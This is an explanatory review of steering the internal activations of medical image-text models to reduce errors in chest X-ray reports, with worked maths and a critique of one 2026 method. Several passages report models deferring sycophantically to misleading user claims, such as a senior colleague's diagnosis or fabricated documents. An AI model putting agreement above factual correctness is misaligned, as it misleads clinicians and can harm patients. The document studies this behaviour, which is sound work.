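# Steering the internal features of medical image-text models

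## What medical image-text models get wrong and what steering is

Medical image-text models (also called medical vision-language models) take a medical image, often with some text, and produce or match text about it. Given a chest X-ray, such a model can draft a radiology report, answer a question about the image, or find the best-matching report in a collection. The drafts usually read well, but they also describe findings that the image does not show, leave out findings that it does show, and refer to earlier scans that the model was not given.

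Steering is one way to change this behaviour. It alters the numbers a model computes internally while it runs, without changing the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). Most research on steering medical models concerns chest X-rays and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### The parts of a model

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main designs. A model that writes reports usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the X-ray into a set of vectors (lists of numbers), typically one for each small patch of the image. A connector, which can be as simple as one matrix multiplication, converts those vectors into the format that the language decoder accepts. The decoder then writes the report one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each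 step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

Models differ in how the image reaches the decoder. LLaVA-Med, an open biomedical model, places the converted image vectors in front of the prompt, so image and text form a single sequence. The decoder carries visual detail into the report through self-attention, in which each position in the sequence draws information from earlier positions. BiomedGPT keeps its encoder and decoder separate, and each decoder layer includes a cross-attention step that draws image information directly from the encoder's output.

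This may matter for steering. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, tried the same kind of edit on both models and found LLaVA-Med harder to steer. They suspect that a prefix design spreads the image information too widely for a simple edit to act on. This can't be the full explanation, because Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, used a different kind of edit to improve the reports of LLaVA-Rad, which has the same basic design as LLaVA-Med.

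Some models have no decoder. BiomedCLIP encodes an image and a sentence separately and scores how well they match, so it can rank existing sentences but cannot write new ones.

### The errors

The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Situation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | The lungs are clear | "Small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) |
| Missing finding | Enlarged heart and a broken rib | "The heart is enlarged." |
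| Wrong location | Opacity in the right lower lung | "Opacity in the left lower lung" |
| Wrong severity | Large pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | "Tiny pneumothorax" |
| Invented comparison | A single scan, with no earlier one supplied | "The effusion has grown since the prior study." |
| Deference to a misleading prompt | Clear lungs, and a question which mentions that a senior colleague has diagnosed pneumonia | "Yes, this is consistent with pneumonia." |

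Researchers usually define these errors by comparing the generated report with a radiologist's reference report. *CRIMSON* (2026), a proposal for scoring generated reports, defines a false finding as an abnormality that appears only in the generated report, and a missing finding as one that appears only in the reference report. Errors of location or severity can arise only for findings that appear in both. *CRIMSON* treats "small" in place of "large" as a significant error, because it could change how urgently someone treats the patient, but treats "small" in place of "tiny" as negligible. The radiologists who graded reports for *TransXplainRRG* (2026) also treated failure to mention a clinically important device as a potential risk.

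Models learn to invent comparisons with earlier scans from the reports they are trained on. Radiologists routinely compare a scan with the last one, and Ramesh and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite, found references to earlier exams in over 76% of the training reports in MIMIC-CXR, the main public collection. A model trained on such reports learns "no interval change" as a stock phrase and generates it even for a patient's only scan. Wrongly describing a finding as stable can delay treatment.

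Deference to the user is called sycophancy, which *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) defines as a tendency to put agreement with the user above factual correctness. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes tests that go beyond one leading question, in which the user pushes back for up to ten turns, sometimes with an image of a fabricated document.

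### How researchers count the errors

Three collections of chest X-rays supply most of the data. MIMIC-CXR holds about 377,000 images with their reports, all from a single institution. IU-Xray, from Indiana University, is far smaller, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues drew 3,307 usable frontal studies from it. Researchers use it to check whether a result from MIMIC-CXR holds up on images from elsewhere. They also take their printed examples from it, since the MIMIC-CXR licence forbids reproducing images and reports. CheXpert, from Stanford, is both a dataset and a labelling program. The program scans a report for 14 observations, such as pleural effusion or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and marks them as present, absent or uncertain. Because the labels come from the report, they leave out anything the radiologist overlooked. CheXpert Plus is a newer release of the dataset.

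Four automatic scores recur:

- GREEN uses a language model to compare a generated report with the reference and count clinically significant errors. It has six categories: false finding, missing finding, wrong location, wrong severity, false comparison and missing comparison.
- RadGraph F1 measures how far two reports agree on anatomical structures, observations and the relations between them.
- CheXbert F1 measures how far two reports agree on the 14 CheXpert observations, which a newer labelling program extracts from each.
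- RadCliQ combines RadGraph and CheXbert measures with two general measures of text similarity, in proportions fitted to radiologists' preferences.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items in the generated report that also appear in the reference) and recall (the share of items in the reference that also appear in the generated report). It runs from 0 to 1, and current models score far below 1 on the stricter measure. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, Alzughaibi (2026) ran RadVLM, an open chest X-ray model, on 3,000 public studies and obtained a mean RadGraph F1 of 0.251.

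All four scores compare one text with another without using the image. If a radiologist didn't mention an old healed fracture and a model correctly reports it, that counts as a false finding. Human grading avoids this problem but is noisy. When a second radiologist rated the risk posed by the *TransXplainRRG* reports, agreement with the first reached a weighted kappa of 0.446, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

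### How often current models make them

Published hallucination rates vary widely, partly because researchers define "hallucination" differently. Some count any error, including omissions, while others count only statements that nobody could have derived from the image.

The most careful human comparison is *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It uses the narrow meaning of hallucination, which is content that a single frontal X-ray cannot support, such as a comparison, a measurement or the patient's history. Three thoracic radiologists graded reports on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul, without knowing which reports came from the five medical models and which from the hospital's own staff. Hallucinations appeared in 5.4% to 17.4% of the reports from the four open models and in 0.1% of the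 staff's. The graders also found an unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 16.8% to 43.0% of the open models' reports and in 13.9% of the staff's. The reference reports in all these datasets are fallible too, and residents wrote many of the ones in this study. The fifth model, AIRead, had fewer serious misses than the staff, at 5.3%, and a comparable hallucination rate, at 0.3%. AIRead is a closed commercial product made by Soombit.ai, which is listed among the study authors' affiliations.

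Error rates are much higher under the broad meaning. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models, including the commercial GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 856 MIMIC-CXR images with three kinds of request. Depending on the model, 61.9% to 82.3% of the outputs contained at least one false or missing finding. Part of this comes from the requests. One asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that might explain the image, which invites speculation even about a healthy patient. The five models that generate text erred on that request at least 96.5% of the time. Of the 44,888 errors across all requests, half were false findings and 30% were missing ones, while wrong locations and severities were much less common. The models over-reported common conditions and missed rarer ones, including 71.2% of the pneumothoraces.

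RadVLM makes a different mix of errors. Using GREEN, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted 15,379 significant errors in its reports on 3,314 test images from MIMIC-CXR, or between four and five per report. These included 7,888 missing findings, 5,305 false findings, 1,040 wrong locations and 881 wrong severities. There were only 194 false comparisons, probably because the researchers had removed references to earlier scans from the data. A specialist model that writes short reports seems to err mainly by omitting findings, while a wordy general model seems to err mainly by adding false ones, but this contrast is tentative because the two studies count errors differently.

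*CPVB-RG* (2026) has one of the more favourable results. Radiologists who worked with its developers judged 60.7% of 135 generated reports completely correct, another 28.9% correct apart from minor omissions, and the rest, about one in ten, worse.

Some of the wrong answers have little to do with the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. When the new X-ray had the opposite label, a correct answer should have changed. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Three other image-text models did respond to the image, but they still repeated about half of their correct answers after the swap had made those answers wrong. On the full question set, a language model given no image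 scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that received one. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

The leading commercial models are improving quickly. In September 2025, radiologists scored 83% on Radiology's Last Exam, a set of deliberately hard cases, and the best model scored about 30%. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that the Google model had overtaken trainees on the same 50 cases by November. The 2026 version has 200 cases, deducts points for confident wrong answers and gives zero for "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Open-weight models and models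 built for medicine did worst, attempting nearly every case and often giving confident wrong answers. Even the leading models still miss findings. In a small test of seven frontier systems on 32 real cases, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found that models stop reading an image after the first finding.

### What steering does

A decoder computes one vector, called an activation, for each token at every layer. In RadVLM, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model has 36 layers, so a report of 100 tokens involves 3,600 activations.

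The layers work on a running total. A token enters as a vector, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received:

h(next layer) = h + update

Here h is the activation that arrives at a layer. The running total is called the residual stream, and its final value determines the probabilities of the next token. Because layers add to the total rather than replace it, anything a researcher adds at layer 16 carries into all later layers. It also affects the tokens that follow through attention.

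A direction is another list of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying it with an activation entry by entry and summing the products gives one number, which measures how far the activation points that way. Steering rests on the hypothesis that some directions correspond to things a person would recognise, such as the habit of comparing with an earlier scan. The basic edit is then one line:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, which some papers write as λ. A positive α pushes the activation towards what v represents, a negative α pushes it away, and zero leaves the model as it was. Suppose v represents comparison language and the model is about to generate "unchanged" for a patient's first scan. Subtracting some of v in the middle layers should lower the probability of "unchanged", and the sentence may end with "clear" instead. If v also partly represents a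 diagnosis, the edit will affect that too.

Directions come from two main sources. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) explains that the classical method contrasts examples that have a property with examples that lack it. The alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature with a direction and, for every token, a value that is usually zero. Researchers can then scale a feature's value, or ablate the feature by setting its value to zero.

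Steering cannot supply evidence that the model never extracted. If the image encoder missed a faint nodule, pushing the decoder towards "nodule" will make the word more likely in every report, including reports on healthy patients.

### Steering and its alternatives

Prompting is the easiest alternative. Wang and Li cut error rates by 18 to 75 percentage points, depending on the model, when they replaced an open request for findings with a yes-or-no question about a single finding. But someone has to choose which finding to ask about, and the model gives yes-or-no answers instead of a report.

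Changing the decoding means adjusting the next-token probabilities after the model has computed them. Visual contrastive decoding, for instance, runs the model on both the real image and a distorted copy, then favours tokens whose probability depends on the real image. This doubles the computation for each report. Steering adds almost no computation because the vector is added within a single run.

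Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training. The standard way to prevent invented comparisons is to delete references to earlier scans from the training reports and retrain. Li and colleagues accept that this works, but object that developers must repeat it for every new version of a model, and that the retrained model can no longer describe change even when an earlier scan is available. A steering edit can be turned on for a first scan and off for a follow-up. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, by generating many reports and reinforcing those that score well. One such run on RadVLM took about 350 hours of processor time on H200 chips. Steering tends to bring smaller gains than either method. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe their own steering gains as moderate by comparison, and do not offer steering as a replacement. They value it for the view it gives of the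 model's workings. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), a study of Microsoft's report generator MAIRA-2, gives a similar reason for the work, that interpretable features may help developers build safer models.

Unlike prompting, steering requires the ability to read and change activations in the middle of a run, which in practice means having the weights. Companies that offer their models only through a website or a programming interface could steer those models themselves, but a hospital or an outside researcher cannot. This rules out outside steering of most leading systems, including AIRead and the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the comparisons above. The remaining models mostly have higher error rates, so steering has plenty to correct, but a gain on one of them is weak evidence about what the same edit would do in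 a stronger model.

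## Building a steering direction from contrasting examples

The simplest way to find a steering vector is to run a model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that don't, then subtract one average activation from the other. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave the method its usual name and tested it on text-only models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The method requires no training, and computing a vector took them less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

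### The mean-difference procedure

To suppress invented comparisons in this way, a researcher would do the following:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour, such as "The effusion is unchanged" and "There is an effusion", each with the same image.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activation at one layer and one token position, often the last.
3. Average the activations on each side and subtract: v = mean(with comparison) − mean(without comparison).
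4. Divide v by its length, so that the strength α alone sets the size of the edit.
5. Add αv at that layer while the model writes, with a negative α to suppress the behaviour, and repeat with other layers and strengths on a separate set of cases to find the best setting.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for comparison language and one for fluid around the lung. Two texts with comparisons give (4, 1) and (5, 3), and their partners give (1, 1) and (2, 2). The averages are (4.5, 2) and (1.5, 1.5), so the difference is (3, 0.5), or (0.99, 0.16) after normalisation. With α = −2, an activation of (4, 2) becomes (2.03, 1.67). The edit mainly lowers the number for comparison language, but it also lowers the number for fluid. This side effect, which researchers call entanglement, occurs because the texts with comparisons happened to mention slightly more fluid.

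Panickssery and colleagues made the two sides of each pair almost identical. Both sides used the same multiple-choice question, followed on one side by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and on the other by the letter of the other answer. They tried every layer and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the smaller of their two models. In the larger one, adding a hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Adding a sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Large steering strengths made the models' free text worse, so the researchers used small ones.

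Medical images rarely come in closely matched pairs, since nobody has the same patient's X-ray with and without pneumonia on the same day. But a steering direction can be computed without pairs, because the average of the differences between paired examples equals the difference between the two groups' averages. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) built one of their vectors from 30 pneumonia X-rays and 30 unrelated normal ones.

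Researchers can partly predict which behaviours will respond to steering. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 behaviours in Llama 2 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Steering was more reliable when the difference vectors from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two sides of the contrast overlapped little along the resulting vector. Researchers can check both before steering. Braun also found that different prompt formats produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well, so a vector that works does not necessarily identify a unique direction for the behaviour in the model.

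The basic edit also adds the same amount everywhere. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in two general image-text models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The image strongly affects the probability of only a few tokens in an answer, but a constant edit disturbs every token. In a radiology report, for example, an edit meant for the word "unchanged" also acts on "pneumothorax".

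### Invented comparisons and the cleaned-report remedy

Invented comparisons are a convenient target because an earlier attempt to solve the problem by retraining left suitable pairs. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, got their figure of 76% for MIMIC-CXR by searching the reports for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable". The figure somewhat overstates the problem because "change" can also describe a finding, as in "emphysematous change".

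They then edited 103 reports by hand to remove references to earlier exams and trained two small language models on the results. FilBERT flags sentences that contain such references, and GILBERT marks individual words for deletion. Running GILBERT over the whole collection produced a cleaned copy, which Li and colleagues call CXR-PRO. It still contains 82,074 of the original 259,376 keywords. Deleting words also leaves some broken sentences, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

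Ramesh and colleagues retrained CXR-RePaiR, a system that assembles a report from existing sentences, on the cleaned copy. They evaluated its output against reference reports from which medical annotators had removed the comparisons. The gains were consistent but small, with the best RadGraph F1 rising from 0.108 to 0.111.

Li and colleagues object that this remedy is costly and loses real comparisons, but they don't dispute that it reduces invented ones. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The team fine-tuned a report generator on 19,806 cleaned reports, and the number of lines that mentioned an earlier exam fell only from 1.34 to 1.28 per report. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references during cleaning.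 The team also fine-tuned an already trained model instead of training one from the start on cleaned data.

Banerjee and colleagues had more success with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of original and cleaned reports to make the cleaned one more probable. This cut the lines to between 0.28 and 0.42 per report, depending on how heavily the training weighted the lines that differed. The variant with the largest cut seems to have become less accurate. Expert readers found a major error in 85% of its reports on 33 studies, compared with 64% before the training.

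The objection about losing real comparisons applies only to training on reports that contain none. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, kept the comparisons and trained MedGemma-4B, an open medical model, with the patient's earlier studies where these existed, along with other views and the reason for the exam. When tested without this context, the model used comparison words in 25.8% of its impressions (the short summaries that close a report), down from 43.8% for a version trained on single images. Both figures are probably too high, because the word list includes terms like "increased" that don't always imply an earlier scan. Training took a single pass through the data on one H100 processor, which is a modest amount of computing.

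Some newer systems follow the same principle. MAIRA-2 accepts earlier images and reports (*TRACE*, 2026), and the prompts in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) include an earlier scan only when there is one. But most report generators still work from a single image, according to *GRCD* (2026). Steering is better justified as a low-effort patch for existing models, which a hospital could combine with better training.

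### Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering

In February 2026 Li and colleagues proposed a more elaborate contrast, which they call Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering. It is meant to deal with entanglement. Radiologists write "worsened" about sick patients, so a plain average of texts with comparisons may contain disease as well as comparison, and subtracting it could turn "pneumonia" into "normal". The method works only on impressions and builds its vector as follows:

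1. Pair each original MIMIC-CXR impression with its cleaned version from CXR-PRO. This gave 84,631 pairs, of which the researchers used a curated set of 5,000.
2. Run the model on both versions with the same image. Record the activation of the last token at every decoder layer, join the layers into one long vector, and subtract the cleaned version's vector from the original's.
3. Have a language model (gpt-oss, with 20 billion parameters) split each original report into findings and sort them into categories such as improved, worsened, unchanged and device-related.
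4. For each category, compute the first principal component of the difference vectors, which is the direction along which they vary most.
5. Apply QR factorisation to these category directions. It keeps the first one, removes from the second whatever overlaps with the first, removes from the third whatever overlaps with the first two, and so on, scaling each result to length one.
6. Average the results and scale the average to length one.

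The edit differs slightly from plain addition:

h′ = ‖h‖ · norm(h/‖h‖ + λv)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and norm(·) scales a vector to length one. The formula changes the activation's direction but keeps its length, because later layers may handle activations of unusual length badly. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, with v = (0, 1) and λ = −0.3. Scaling h gives (0.6, 0.8), adding λv gives (0.6, 0.5), and restoring the length gives (3.84, 3.20). The second number falls as intended, but the first rises from 3 to 3.84 even though v doesn't involve it, so the edit also amplifies the rest of the activation.

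Li and colleagues tried several ways of applying the vector. In one, they edited the outputs of all decoder layers, including the word embeddings. In another, they edited only the outputs of the attention steps. In a third, GentleInject, they made one large edit to the first token at the first layer, without preserving its length. In a fourth, ICV-Token, they placed the vector in front of the decoder's input as an extra token and didn't edit the activations.

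### What the factorisation can and cannot do

QR factorisation can't guarantee that the vector carries no clinical content, which is what Li and colleagues mean when they call it "strictly orthogonal to the visual manifold". The factorisation makes the category directions perpendicular to one another, but it doesn't use image activations or disease directions, so it can't ensure that the result is perpendicular to those. The new vectors also span the same space as the old ones, so their average can still include any clinical content in the category directions.

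The averaging could remove some of that content. If all categories share a style of comparison but differ in clinical content, an average should keep the style and dilute the rest. A plain average does this too, and QR can make the dilution less effective. Let the style be s = (1, 0, 0), and let two categories have directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the second and third numbers represent clinical content.

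- The plain average is (1, 0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.82 with s.
- QR scales the first direction to (0.71, 0.71, 0). Removing the overlap from the second leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which scales to (0.41, −0.41, 0.82). Their average points along (0.79, 0.21, 0.58), which has a cosine of 0.79 with s.

The overlap between the two categories is their common style, so QR removes style from the second direction and leaves mostly clinical content. The result also depends on column order. If the second category goes first, the average points along (0.79, 0.58, 0.21). Its cosine with s is still 0.79, but it is 30 degrees from the average in the original order and contains a different mixture of clinical content.

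The loss grows as the category directions get closer to pure style, which is the opposite of what one would want. For the category directions (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), the plain average has a cosine of 0.97 with s, but the QR average has a cosine of only 0.82, worse than either category direction alone (0.95). With four categories that consist almost entirely of style, the QR average would approach a cosine of 0.5.

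The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and the published algorithm has no step to fix it. If the second direction in the first example came out reversed, the cosine would drop to 0.21 for the QR average and to zero for the plain average. Standard software also subtracts the mean of the data before finding the direction of greatest variation. If Li and colleagues did that within each category, they discarded whatever all the pairs share, which they expect to be the comparison style.

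The vector may still work in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from the results. These don't include a version that uses a plain average instead of QR, so they can't show what QR adds.

### Results on three models

Li and colleagues measured three things on 1,000 test cases from each dataset. The FilBERT score is the FilBERT classifier's estimate of whether a text refers to an earlier exam. The cue-word rate is the share of tokens that belong to phrases such as "stable", "compared to" or "larger". Macro-F1, used as a proxy for clinical accuracy, is the average F1 over the 14 CheXpert observations.

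| Model and data | Edit and strength | FilBERT score | Cue-word rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedGPT, MIMIC-CXR | None | 0.2373 | 0.0081 | 0.2242 |
| BiomedGPT, MIMIC-CXR | Attention outputs, −0.3 | 0.1889 | 0.0079 | 0.3208 |
| BiomedGPT, MIMIC-CXR | All layers, −0.3 | 0.2311 | 0.0046 | 0.3153 |
| BiomedGPT, MIMIC-CXR | ICV-Token, 0 | 0.2373 | 0.0081 | 0.2950 |
| BiomedGPT, CheXpert Plus | None | 0.2230 | 0.1576 | 0.3030 |
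| BiomedGPT, CheXpert Plus | Attention outputs, −0.5 | 0.1532 | 0.1720 | 0.3234 |
| BiomedGPT, IU-Xray | None | 0.1980 | 0.1663 | 0.4115 |
| BiomedGPT, IU-Xray | All layers, −0.1 | 0.1241 | 0.1195 | 0.4162 |
| VED, MIMIC-CXR | None | 0.2703 | 0.0111 | 0.1769 |
| VED, MIMIC-CXR | All layers, −0.1 | 0.2887 | 0.0112 | 0.1706 |
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | None | 0.0505 | 0.0000 | 0.1837 |
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | All layers, −0.2 | 0.0505 | 0.0000 | 0.1837 |

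The main result, in the second row, is that editing BiomedGPT's attention outputs lowered the FilBERT score from 0.2373 to 0.1889 and raised macro-F1 from 0.2242 to 0.3208. The model appeared to invent fewer comparisons and become more accurate. A simpler vector, built from all the pairs without sorting them into categories, did worse. With GentleInject, it barely changed the FilBERT score and lowered macro-F1 to 0.1720. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that sorting and QR together solve the entanglement problem.

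They also ran three controls: random vectors, their own vector with its entries shuffled, and vectors perpendicular to it. None suppressed comparisons, which is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction and isn't just a reaction to being disturbed. We can infer little from these controls about the clinical gain, which is the more surprising half of the result.

The ICV-Token row makes that gain look doubtful. The strength there is zero, and the FilBERT score and cue-word rate match the baseline to four decimal places, which suggests that the reports didn't change. Yet macro-F1 is 0.07 higher than the baseline. Something other than the edit, perhaps a difference in how the researchers generated or scored the baseline, may account for nearly three quarters of the reported improvement. The best edit gains only 0.026 over the ICV-Token row, close to the 0.020 and 0.022 that edits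 to the attention outputs gained on CheXpert Plus and IU-Xray. A gain of about 0.02 is a more believable estimate.

The evidence on invented comparisons is also mixed. In the headline result, the cue-word rate fell only from 0.0081 to 0.0079. On CheXpert Plus it rose, which breaks the researchers' own rule that a valid improvement must lower it. The number of sentences with cue words fell by 26% on MIMIC-CXR and 41% on IU-Xray, but by only 2% on CheXpert Plus, where the FilBERT score had fallen by 31%. Preference training cut lines with references to earlier exams by 69% to 79% in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, though on a different model and with a longer word list.

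The number of cue-word sentences fell but the cue-word rate hardly did, as one would expect if the reports simply got shorter. The four examples that Li and colleagues print fit this. In one, several sentences about effusions, edema, an enlarged heart and pacemaker leads shrink to "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions." The pairs could be the cause, because GILBERT can only delete. The cleaned side of each pair therefore tends to be shorter, and a vector that separates the two sides may partly encode length. Clinical content also changes in the examples. Moderate edema becomes mild in one, and large effusions become small in another, which matches the reference report.

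The FilBERT score has problems as a measure. Ramesh and colleagues trained the classifier on about 80 of their 103 hand-edited reports, and it classified about 91% of the rest correctly. GILBERT, which produced the cleaned half of the pairs, learned from the same reports, so the vector and the score used to evaluate it depend on the same narrow definition of a comparison. It is also unclear whether a lower score is better. Li and colleagues define the score in one place as the probability that a report contains no history, which would make a lower score worse, but they treat lower as better everywhere else. LLaVA-Med's reports contain no cue words and score 0.05, which suggests that lower is better, as the table assumes. But one edit to the VED model removed every cue word and raised the score from 0.27 to 0.46, which suggests the opposite. Lower is probably better, since Ramesh and colleagues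 built FilBERT to flag references to earlier exams.

Li and colleagues call their results on CheXpert Plus and IU-Xray zero-shot because they computed the vector from MIMIC-CXR alone. The vector worked on both datasets, but it needed different settings. The best strength for the attention outputs was −0.3 on MIMIC-CXR, −0.5 on CheXpert Plus and −0.1 on IU-Xray, and on IU-Xray editing all layers suppressed comparisons better. The researchers report the best setting for each dataset and seem to have chosen it on the same cases they scored. A hospital with a new scanner and its own reporting style would need labelled cases to find its own setting, and should expect somewhat weaker results than those reported.

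### Whether architecture decides what steering can do

The method didn't work on the other two models. On VED, a small model with a two-layer decoder, the FilBERT score and macro-F1 both got slightly worse. On LLaVA-Med, it had no effect. Li and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA-Med's design, which lacks BiomedGPT's cross-attention.

Their data barely support this. VED also has cross-attention, yet the method failed there, so cross-attention alone isn't enough. They attribute the failure to the model's simplicity. A vector built from only 50 hand-picked pairs, most differing by a single word, did lower VED's FilBERT score from 0.2703 to 0.2220, but the cue-word rate rose, so even this isn't a clear success. On CheXpert Plus, the full method did reduce VED's sentences with cue words from 1.80 to 1.27 per report.

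LLaVA-Med is a poor test because its cue-word rate was zero before steering, so its reports contained no comparisons for the method to remove. The edit may also have been too weak. Li and colleagues scale their vector to length one across all layers together, so each layer gets a smaller share in a model with many layers, unless the code rescales it. Macro-F1 stayed the same to four decimal places, which is consistent with an edit that hardly changed the text.

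Other models with the same basic design do respond to steering. Zhang and colleagues reduced hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on several tests with everyday images by adjusting the steering strength at each token according to how much the image mattered there. Steering also shifted the answers of the chest X-ray models that Farina and colleagues tested, though not necessarily for the better. Together with the gains on LLaVA-Rad and a learned feature in MAIRA-2 that removes comparisons, these results make a general barrier to steering this design unlikely. Architecture may still affect how easy steering is or which layers to edit. Testing this would require steering both kinds of model on an error that both make.

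The more basic limit is that a direction built from report texts is the same for every patient. *LEAD* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead trains disease classifiers on the image and feeds their features into every decoder layer of Qwen3-VL, another model that puts image and prompt in one sequence. Learned gates control how much each token receives. This changes the weights, so it isn't steering in the sense used here, and it requires the training that steering avoids. But what it adds to the activations depends on the X-ray, whereas a fixed vector can only make the model more or less likely to use certain language.

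## Learning a dictionary of internal features

Better-matched examples reduce entanglement but may not remove it, because models seem to store more concepts than an activation has numbers, which researchers call superposition. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and represents far more than 4,096 concepts, the concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular, so measuring along one concept's direction also picks up parts of others. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) reproduced the effect in a small network that had to pass 32 inputs through 8 numbers. The trained network dropped the 10 least important inputs and represented the other 22, sometimes by putting two inputs at opposite ends of one direction.

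Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers, with comparison language at (1, 0) and fluid around the lung at (0, 1). A third concept, a pacemaker, has to share these two dimensions and lies at (0.6, 0.8). A sentence about a pacemaker gives the activation (1.8, 2.4). This activation measures 1.8 along the comparison direction, although the sentence contains no comparison, and subtracting the comparison vector would damage the description of the pacemaker.

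A sparse autoencoder is designed to avoid this mistake by describing each activation with as few concepts as possible. The activation (1.8, 2.4) equals 1.8 of comparison plus 2.4 of fluid, but it also equals 3 of pacemaker. Both descriptions are exact, but the pacemaker description uses one concept instead of two.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder of its own, unrelated to the image encoder and language decoder of the model under study. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, give the standard form:

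z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Here h is the activation, z is the list of feature values and ĥ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction is b plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training leaves the medical model unchanged and adjusts only the matrices and constants, to minimise

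loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + γ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature values, and γ sets the weight of that sum. In the example, the penalty is 3γ for the pacemaker description and 4.2γ for the alternative.

This penalty also makes the feature values too small. When Bal kept the choice of active features fixed and refitted only their values, the values rose by 22.5% on average. The Top-K rule avoids the problem by dropping the penalty. The encoder scores every feature, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With scores of 5, 3, 0.4 and −1 and k = 2, the values become 5, 3, 0 and 0. Refitting a Top-K dictionary left the average value almost unchanged. However, a feature that never reaches the top k, known as a dead feature, gets no training signal and may stay at zero permanently.

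In a nested, or Matryoshka, dictionary, the earlier features tend to represent broader concepts. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192. The first 128 features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full 8,192, and the loss averages the four errors. In one of their dictionaries, the median feature fired on about 40,000 images in the first group and on 1,200 in the last. The MAIRA-2 dictionary is also nested.

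To steer with a dictionary, a researcher changes some of the values in z, which gives z′, and adds only the resulting difference to the activation:

h′ = h + αW_dec(z′ − z)

Replacing h with the decoded z′ would be simpler but would discard whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues point out that the measured effect then reflects both the edit and the reconstruction error. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues blended the decoded version into the activation in RadVLM, results got sharply worse once it made up a quarter of the mixture.

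### Image encoder or language decoder

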